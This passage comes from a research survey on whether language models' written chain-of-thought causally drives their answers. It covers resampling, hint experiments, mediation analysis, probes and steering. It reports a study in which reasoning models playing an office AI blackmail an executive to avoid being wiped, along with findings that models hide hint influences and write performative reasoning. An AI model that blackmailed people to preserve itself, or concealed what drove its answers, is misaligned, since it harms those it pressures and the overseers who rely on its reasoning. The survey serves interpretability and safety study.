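In the table above, this is 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. The second probability includes runs in which the model writes the same step again, so the formula is equivalent to

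advantage = (1 − probability of the step) × (effect of the step compared with its alternatives),

or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A step that the model writes 99% of the time can't have an advantage above 0.01, even if the answer depends on it completely. If the model always writes the step, the advantage is zero, and the filtered score has no alternatives to use. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their score is already unreliable when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ from the original.

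Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly every time. No step has any advantage, even though a different value for one part might have changed the answer. They don't regard this as a flaw, because no step helps predict the answer. Granger's criterion counts a step as a cause only if it helps with that prediction, so it misses causes that never vary. Testing for such a cause requires a change that the model would not make by itself.

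A step can also score low because the alternatives lead to the same answer. Suppose the model would usually account for the leading zero if it didn't convert 66666 to decimal. It would then usually answer 19 either way, so the conversion would score close to zero even in a chain that relied on it throughout.

This limit weakens one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. With thinking mode on, the correct answer was likely from the first step in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's chains, up from 24%, mostly because there were fewer chains in which it never became likely. Du and colleagues infer that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the first step comes from continuations that contain a full chain of reasoning, so it would also be high for a model that had to write out its working and always got it right. GSM8K's word problems had relatively few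 influential steps by this measure, yet the models that Kurtulush tested lost most of their accuracy on GSM8K when they couldn't reason in writing.

### When a removed idea comes back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to identify causes, because the model could have written many others. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against an interview 99% of the time, but the sentence had a tiny causal effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

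In their main experiment, four reasoning models played Alex, an office AI. Alex learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

A model often restored a deleted idea a few sentences later, which is a form of compensation. Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns with a *resilience* score. They resample from the deleted sentence, find the new sentence closest to it in meaning, and resample again from there if the two are still similar. The score is the number of rounds in which the idea keeps returning. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of statement.

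The researchers then recalculated importance using only runs in which the idea never came back. Survival statements scored about 0.001–0.003. If blackmail were a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, these scores would correspond to a change of roughly three percentage points in its probability. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

This second filter is more likely to bias the score than the first, because it selects runs by what the model wrote later. Suppose deleting an early plan makes no difference, and the model still blackmails the executive in half its runs, always writing a plan when it does. The runs without a plan then contain no blackmail, so the deleted sentence gets a high score even though it had no effect. This may explain some of the high score for planning.

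Selection is less likely to explain the low score of survival statements, and inserting such statements also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim to rule out self-preservation as a motive. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, so deleting a sentence about survival didn't remove the model's reason for writing it.

### Handwritten and resampled replacements

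Macar and colleagues also tested whether the origin of a replacement sentence matters. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from a different chain by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

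The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero, while some on-policy sentences eliminated blackmail. On-policy replacements also partly meet Leamer's demand for relations that survive an intervention, because the experimenter makes only changes that the model might have made itself.

The advantage of on-policy text was less clear in mathematics. The table shows how often the model ignored an inserted sentence or changed its plan immediately afterwards. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

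| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Even in the blackmail scenario, the difference in effect between handwritten and resampled sentences may come from their content as well as their origin. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", answered an idea the model had just proposed. A specific objection might have more effect whoever wrote it. Sentences that an AI agent composed with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence more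 probable is evidently not enough to match the effect of resampling.

### The cost of precision

If two answers are about equally common, 100 continuations in each condition give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for the difference in an answer's frequency between conditions. Halving that margin takes four times as many continuations. Even at 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400. If the chain is about 4,200 tokens long, like those in *Thought Anchors*, and the average continuation is half that length, the total is roughly 30 million tokens.

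In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to study two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations at each position, most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The chance of each answer stayed level or drifted slowly, except at a few forking points where it changed abruptly. An experimenter can therefore generate fewer continuations by pooling results from neighbouring positions between forks. In one setting, pooling made 30 continuations per position as informative as about 100. At the largest forks, though, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

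Du and colleagues pooled results in a similar way. They used 50 continuations per step, which without pooling is enough to reliably detect only a change of about 28 percentage points between neighbouring steps. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 per step. With pooling, they found that only about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 points.

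The other 98% may also have had some effect. Du and colleagues counted a change only if it was very probably larger than 10 points and they could assign it to a single step, which left 7,563 of the 17,310 changes they had detected. The method can also attribute the combined effect of several steps to one. In simulations where the probability climbed gradually over five steps, it labelled a single step as influential 81% of the time. Such climbs seem to be uncommon in the real chains, but when they occur, many small steps matter together.

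### Deleting sentences without resampling

AttriCoT, a method that IBM researchers presented at a workshop of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, avoids repeated sampling. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one sentence at a time and leave everything else in place. They then run the text through the model once and record how probable it finds each later sentence, exactly as written. For each sentence t, they fit the equation

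average log-probability of t = constant + Σ βₛₜ × (1 if earlier sentence s is present, 0 if not).

With single deletions and no further adjustment, βₛₜ is the fall in t's average log-probability when s is deleted. If deleting "604 + 40 = 644" lowers the average log-probability of "644 + 3 = 647" from −0.1 to −1.3, the score is 1.2. A chain of 144 sentences needs about 144 runs, plus one for each part of the question, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

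Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences together and measuring how far the probability of a later sentence fell. Across four models and five sets of problems, AttriCoT's rankings produced a larger fall than those from the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 comparisons. They also beat rankings from language models that had only read the text. The evaluation favours AttriCoT somewhat, because the test and the method both use deletion and log-probability.

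AttriCoT also differs from resampling in that it estimates how much the words in one existing chain depend on earlier words, not what the model would have written otherwise. Deleting the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal might barely affect the lines after it, because the conversion would still be there. Redundant sentences are a problem here too. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting pairs, which improved the rankings only slightly. Their equation adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a case where either of two sentences is enough.

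### Judging importance from the text

Influential steps are difficult to pick out by reading, though doing so would take much less compute than resampling. Du and colleagues show why with two sentences from one geometry solution. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" did not change the chance of the eventual answer, but "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

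Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step, and compared the ratings with the resampling results. Because those results are also estimates, even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score. They calculated the highest score a judge could realistically reach by using half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of that on problems like those used for training, and a sixth on a separate competition.

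Training the models for the task helped, but mostly on chains that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half the realistic maximum. On chains that ended correctly, they reached 10–20% of it. Obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than good ideas. The sentence stating a wrong final answer was also often influential, which gave the trained models an easy clue.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar result when they measured importance with their deletion test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger judge, classified steps correctly at most 60% of the time, while small classifiers that used the reasoning model's activations were right at least 80% of the time.

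Neither study tested the strongest judges of late 2026, and Du and colleagues found that untrained judges improved with size. But even a better judge would lack some of the necessary information. A step's importance in a resampling experiment depends on what the model that wrote the chain would have written in its place, and the finished chain contains only one of the possibilities.

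## Planted hints and the path their influence takes

Resampling relies on variation that the model produces by itself. In a hint experiment, researchers add an influence of their own to the prompt and then look for signs of it in the reasoning:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The experimenter adds a hint that favours a different answer, and the model reasons and answers again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

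*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, depended on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was the Hohokam, it switched. One response said that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another asserted, without mentioning the professor, that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

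The *mention rate* is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of faithfulness, but it does not show whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

### How often models mention a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in each of the prompt's worked examples was in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

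*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives that study's mention rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for R1 with the professor hint, but only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. R1's rate fell to 25% when the hint was a black square next to the suggested option.

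Young tried six similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows the rates for five hints when the same responses are judged in two ways.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword patterns, then a panel of three models |
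|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A mention rate depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. The difference for the professor hint is probably large because a keyword pattern accepts any reference to the professor's belief, while Young asked Claude to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. R1's rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints.

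Some switches also have nothing to do with the hint. Chua and Evans estimate that random variation and sensitivity to the prompt change about 1–5% of answers, compared with the 10–30% that typically switch when there is a cue. In those accidental cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing relevant. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method, reduces this problem by using only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are also open-ended, so a random change is unlikely to produce the hinted answer.

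Newer models still leave influences of this kind out of their written reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions concerned contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicated which side the user favoured. The cue appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in the output of a software tool. When it came from the tool, every model's reasoning less often recorded a decision to suit the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

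In each condition, about half of the answers matched the user's side. Because there were only two sides, some of those answers may have matched by chance. Gema and colleagues also point out that their measure doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

### What silence leaves open

The hint is a possible common cause of the reasoning and the answer, but the experimenter controls it, unlike the hidden causes in economics. If answers reliably change when the hint is present, the hint changed them. This doesn't establish whether the hint affected the answer through the reasoning or by another path.

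The response about the temple mounds doesn't mention the professor, whose opinion may have determined the answer directly. In that case, the false sentence about the Hohokam made no difference. The opinion may instead have made the model more likely to write that sentence, which then led it to the wrong answer. The reasoning influences the answer only in the second case. Mentioning the professor wouldn't show which path the influence took either, because a model could write that it will follow the professor and still give the same answer if someone deleted that sentence.

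A hint inserted into a model's reasoning can change its response. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes three models that normally included a certain element in over 99% of their responses. When researchers inserted a hint against that element into the reasoning, two Qwen models left it out of more than 85% of their responses, and DeepSeek-R1 left it out of 56% to 74%, depending on the hint. The models did not write the inserted text themselves, though, and a hint in the prompt could affect the answer by a route other than the reasoning text.

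Barez and colleagues use hint experiments as part of a broader argument that chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's behaviour. They require faithful reasoning to be sound, causally relevant to the answer, and complete enough to disclose the important causes. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They worry that a doctor may trust a plausible diagnosis without knowing what prompted it.

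In one example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt describes a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and falsely hints that these add up to 32. The model writes 32 in its last step without saying where the number came from. In their view, the steps misrepresent the model's reasoning. But if the model then takes its answer from that last step, the step has influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues don't demand a record of every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument when a reader needs to know about the hint. However, they also infer that chains often work as "post-hoc rationalisations", which low mention rates don't support.

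### Replacing silent reasoning with dots

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. On 500 OpenBookQA science questions, the professor hint switched 174 of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, and their judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in 120 of them. An answer key in data tags switched 488 answers, and the judge found no acknowledgement in 471.

The judge found only 31% of the real acknowledgements in 100 responses that the researchers also labelled by hand. They therefore repeated their later tests on responses that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

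Their filler test replaces the whole silent chain with "..." and leaves the hint in the prompt. If the answer changes, they count the reasoning as faithful, although the test measures influence. For their two larger models, the table gives the share of silent chains that passed. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer.

| Hint | Qwen-3-32B, OpenBookQA | Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | Llama-3.3-70B, OpenBookQA | Llama-3.3-70B, StrategyQA |
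|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 31 of 55 (56%) | 13 of 110 (12%) | 15 of 120 (13%) | 2 of 73 (3%) |
| Answer key in tags | 36 of 146 (25%) | 0 of 160 | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 0 of 188 |
| Black squares | 47 of 65 (72%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |

When the hint was an answer key, Llama kept the hinted answer in 658 of 659 cases after filler replaced its reasoning. The key was still in the prompt, so the model could have taken the answer from there even if it had used the reasoning before. A changed answer is better evidence that the reasoning had an influence, but the unfamiliar filler may have caused some of the changes, because the test doesn't check whether the model returned to its original answer.

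They also used a test that trains a model to forget one reasoning step. Many silent chains passed this test too. But it examines the answer the model gives without written reasoning, so it concerns what the model has stored in its parameters and can't show that the written step had an effect.

To support the idea that responses that don't mention a hint are often just incomplete, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question. For the small model Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 switched responses mentioned the hint was close to 90%. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava respond that if mentions were random, this chance should grow similarly for every hint as more responses are sampled, whereas it stayed nearly flat for the answer key and the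 black squares. But it would also look flat for a hint that a model mentions once in 1,000 responses, reaching only 1.6% after 16.

### Splitting a hint's effect in two

Mediation analysis addresses the path directly. Suppose a hint raises the probability of answer B from 0.2 to 0.8. The experimenter wants to know how much of that 0.6 passes through the written reasoning:

1. The model reasons about the question without the hint, and the experimenter saves the reasoning and the probability of B, here 0.2.
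2. The model reasons with the hint in the prompt, and B now has a probability of 0.8.
3. The experimenter puts the unhinted reasoning after the hinted prompt and asks for an answer.
4. The experimenter puts the hinted reasoning after the prompt without the hint and asks again.

The table gives invented results for all four combinations.

| Probability of B | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
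|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Starting from 0.2, the hinted reasoning alone adds 0.3, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect, and the hint alone adds 0.1, the natural direct effect. These effects sum to 0.4. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the model is given both the hint and the hinted reasoning, perhaps because a weak argument influences the model more when a professor agrees with the conclusion.

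The route credited with the extra 0.2 depends on the order of the changes. If the experimenter adds the hint first and then swaps the reasoning, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.8, so 0.1 of the effect is direct and 0.5 passes through the text. If the experimenter swaps the reasoning first, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, so the text and the direct route each account for 0.3. The text therefore carries five sixths of the effect by the first calculation and half by the second. Both calculations are valid, so a researcher should report all four probabilities.

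To avoid a remainder, statisticians often measure the indirect effect with the treatment already in place, as in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025). This corresponds to adding the hint first. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that the direct and indirect effects then always sum to the total effect.

Mediation analysis assumes that the model treats transplanted reasoning much as it treats its own. This is doubtful if the reasoning refers to a professor who is no longer in the prompt. Using silent chains avoids the most obvious mismatch. Unless the experimenter freezes the activations, as Bürger and colleagues did, the direct effect also includes any change the hint makes to how the model processes the reasoning.

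Paul, West and colleagues (2024) had already applied mediation analysis to written reasoning in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They altered the question, for example by asking whether Poseidon resembles Neptune instead of Vulcan, and measured the fall in accuracy. On GSM8K's word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect (through the written reasoning) of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4's were 21.0 and 30.0, possibly because it could solve more of the altered problems without relying on the written reasoning. Adding a hint gives a simpler comparison because the correct answer stays the same.

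Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects of a hint from the unhinted starting point, so in the worked example they would report 0.3 and 0.1 and leave out the remaining 0.2. With the professor hint, the indirect effect of silent chains differed reliably from zero for all three of their small models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the sets, and smaller for Gemma on two. The answer key influenced answers mostly directly, while the black squares did so mostly through the text. This makes sense, because a model can copy an answer key but has to infer what a black square means.

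Qwen-3-32B was an exception. When the hint was an answer key, its hinted reasoning made the hinted answer slightly less likely once the hint was removed. The reasoning evidently didn't carry the key's influence in those cases, even though it had some effect on the answer.

### Reasoning that already names the answer

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that silent reasoning is not purely post-hoc. Their results show that the text can transmit a hint's influence, but a chain often ends by stating the answer. The silent response about the Hohokam, for example, ended with "The correct answer is (B) Hohokam". If an experimenter moves that text to a prompt that doesn't mention the professor, the model may just copy the B. The indirect effect could then be large even if the hint had determined the answer before the model began writing.

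Macar and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by moving only the beginning of a chain. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions that included a professor's wrong opinion as a hint, and found 40 on which the hint raised the wrong answer's frequency by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the chain's first sentence after the question without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

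The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the model received more of the chain. If the chain had mattered only because it named the answer, most of the rise would have come in a jump at the sentence that named it. Macar and colleagues suggest that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with the hint, which fits that account.

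Their experiment can't show what share of the hint's effect passes through the text, because they selected only chains that had reached the hinted answer. A chain written without any hint might also make the model more likely to answer B if it ended in B. Estimating the share would require a random sample of hinted chains, including those that didn't reach the hinted answer.

When a hint is strong, ordinary resampling can also find few steps that affect the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 situations, and added a cue that they had not. Agreement with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses containing at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer fell from 58% to 15%. Du and colleagues infer that the cue often fixes the answer in advance. But the cue stayed in the prompt, so the model may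 have taken its answer directly from the cue, or it may have written new reasoning each time that led to the same answer. Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the cue would help distinguish these two explanations.

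## Reading and changing the model's internal state

A cue in the prompt may determine a model's answer before the model writes anything, but experiments on the text can show this only indirectly. Researchers who run the model themselves can also check whether its activations already contain the answer, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Answers that a probe finds early

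A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To look for early answers, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the activations at one position, such as the last token of each question. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the model's final answers from those activations. If the probe can also predict the model's answers to new questions, the activations at that position contain information about the answer.

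The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough classifier could add 204 and 443 itself, given activations that encode only those two numbers. A simple probe is less able to do the addition, so its success is better evidence that the model has already computed 647.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed probes at the last token before the reasoning, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. Their probe is the difference between the model's average activations before a yes answer and before a no answer. It scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

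The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen yes question above a randomly chosen no question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Probe's score before the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
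| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on the logic task, where reasoning helped most. On that task, the other four models' probes scored between 0.69 and 0.78.

Before the reasoning starts, the activations depend only on the prompt. A high probe score therefore means that something in the question predicts the answer, which is the same problem as with mixed questions. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than a stored "my answer is A".

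It is useful to compare probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the question. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a text-only classifier scored 0.631 on a model's decisions. Probes of the model's activations did barely better for the first three quarters of the reasoning, scoring 0.64 to 0.68, but reached 0.976 at the end. By then, the activations may just contain what the model has already written.

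### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, a technique called steering. They pushed correct yes answers towards no, and correct no answers towards yes.

Any large disturbance can flip answers, because a model reduced to guessing between two options will change about half of its answers. The researchers therefore also steered the models with random vectors of the same length as the probe's and at right angles to it. The probe's vector flipped more answers than the random ones for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the larger models.

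Some steered chains contained a false claim that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained true facts but ended with a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take the second kind as a sign that the influence bypassed the written reasoning. But they also steered the answer tokens, and they acknowledge that this may have directly biased the choice of answer.

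The falsehoods, however, suggest that the text may have produced the wrong answer after steering changed it. Researchers could test this by moving the steered reasoning into a run without steering, much as they move reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

### Performative reasoning

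Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through their chains. At each point they predicted the final answer in three ways:

1. A probe combined the activations from all the text so far.
2. The model had to answer at once.
3. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer it had reached, or none.

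They call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. If the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor becomes accurate only later, the monitor's accuracy rises much faster than the probe's. They measure performative reasoning by the average difference between these two rates.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (exam questions, mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
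|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's reasoning was performative on easy questions but hardly at all on difficult ones. Difficulty made much less difference for GPT-OSS, whose measured performativity fell by only about half. Within the R1 family, smaller models showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor on the same exam questions, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

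The monitor did not have to name an answer, so it scores badly on any chain that states its conclusion only at the end. A chain in which the model checks four options in turn will look performative if the model's first guess was good, even if the check would have caught a bad guess.

One of R1's chains answered a question about what a certain command prints in Python 3. The probe favored the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the text turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text's answer and the probe's prediction changed. Someone who had looked only at the first 37 steps would have called this chain performative.

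Such reversals are far from universal. In 215 of 522 chains on the exam questions, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred 0.020 times per step in these chains, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether the probe's output shifted before or after the model reconsidered in its written reasoning. For R1 on the exam questions, written reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's output. For GPT-OSS, they tended to come before one. The pattern also changed with the number of steps that counted as "soon after", so the order doesn't show which causes the other.

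### Answers that appear during the reasoning

Probes detect answers later when a task takes several calculations. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the models wrote B = 5 before A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every position and layer.

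Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probes identified B in 50.5% of cases and A, which takes two additions to compute, in 17.9%. During the reasoning, they identified B every time and A in 97.4% of cases. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer Cox's sports questions from knowledge alone, whereas his logic task, like their arithmetic, requires computation that the model does while writing.

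Their probes usually succeeded a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. The probes may simply have detected the upcoming token rather than a settled result, because a model's activations have to favour a 5 just before it writes "5". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities with puzzles that had several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict a wrong candidate and another to predict the final answer, both from the activations at the token just before the text first named that wrong candidate.

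With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. An artificial signal for the answer was then added to the activations to check that the second probe could have found one. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, though the model might encode its answer in some other way.

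The result reversed for Qwen3-8B on exam questions. Probes beat their baselines by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next option the text would mention. The model, the task and the type of probe had all changed, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. A study of early answers evidently needs to probe for both, because either signal can be the stronger one.

### Agreement on 61.9% of steps

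Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the *logit lens*, a method that needs no training. It feeds activations from inside the model straight into the final stage, which converts them into probabilities for the next token. After each step, they labeled the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also labeled whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps.

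Agreement varied widely around that average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, it was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. There is no obvious reason for the 14-billion version to reason so differently from the other two, so some of the variation probably comes from the measure. Both labels are based on the correct answer rather than the model's own, so they count a firm commitment to a wrong answer as no commitment. The text can also count as having "arrived" at the correct answer just by listing the options.

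In 58.0% of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected, the internal reading barely changed during the step. They call these steps "confabulated". Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is good evidence that the answer mostly didn't depend on them. Cutting the reasoning chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because a random cut may come before the model has done enough reasoning to answer.

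### Readable first, therefore idle?

Even if a probe of a model's internal state accurately predicts the final answer before the model starts reasoning, the reasoning may still affect that answer. The probe may be detecting something that correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it.

An early leaning can change, as R1's did on the Python question, or stay the same because the reasoning confirms it.

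A model's internal state may also encode an answer that the model doesn't give when its written reasoning supports a different one. Cox and colleagues found that every model's probe scored at least 0.988 on the anachronism task before the reasoning began. Yet when they replaced correct reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of each model's answers flipped. Replacing the reasoning with dots flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models usually gave the same answer without their reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still lead them to a different answer from the one the probe had found.

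Li and colleagues tried to show that the internal reading matters by removing it. If h is the list of activations and d the direction that stands for the answer's token, they replaced h with

h − α(h · d)d.

With α = 1, the formula removes the part of h that points along d. Li and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever value changed the answer's probability most. Setting α to 10 reverses the part along d and makes it nine times as large. The biggest effect was on a set of planning problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 55% of the 20 questions tested. Suppressing the signal for a token in the late layers makes it hard for the model to write that token, so such an effect is likely no matter when the model settled on its answer.

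### What each kind of change alters

To learn whether a step influences the answer, an experimenter has to change something connected with the step, and methods differ in what they change.

| Method | What the experimenter changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | The words, and so every activation computed from them | The model's parameters |
| Activation patching | Activations at chosen positions and layers | The words already written and the parameters |
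| Attention suppression | Whether later text can use the step's activations | The words already written and the parameters |
| Unlearning | The parameters, which hold the model's stored knowledge | The question and any text the experimenter supplies |

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model solves 304 + 443 and writes 704 in its first line. The experimenter saves the activations at the 704, then runs the model on 204 + 443, where the first line contains 604, and inserts the saved activations at that number. The text still contains 604, but if the model now answers 747 instead of 647, the activations at that position influence the answer.

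Kudo and colleagues patched the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the reasoning often changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. The influence came mainly from the equation the model was completing and the last equation that stated a value it needed.

They kept the written reasoning fixed, though, so a patch to the question couldn't affect the answer by changing what the model wrote. The test therefore measures only the question's direct effect on the answer. That effect was weak, so the model evidently took its numbers from the written reasoning rather than from a result it had stored while reading the question.

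### Subtracting the damage

A patch can also lower accuracy merely by disturbing the model. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) deals with this by patching control positions as well as the reasoning. If D is the fall in performance from patching the reasoning, and C the fall from a matched control patch, its *CoT Mediation Index* for a layer is

max(0, D − C) / (D + C),

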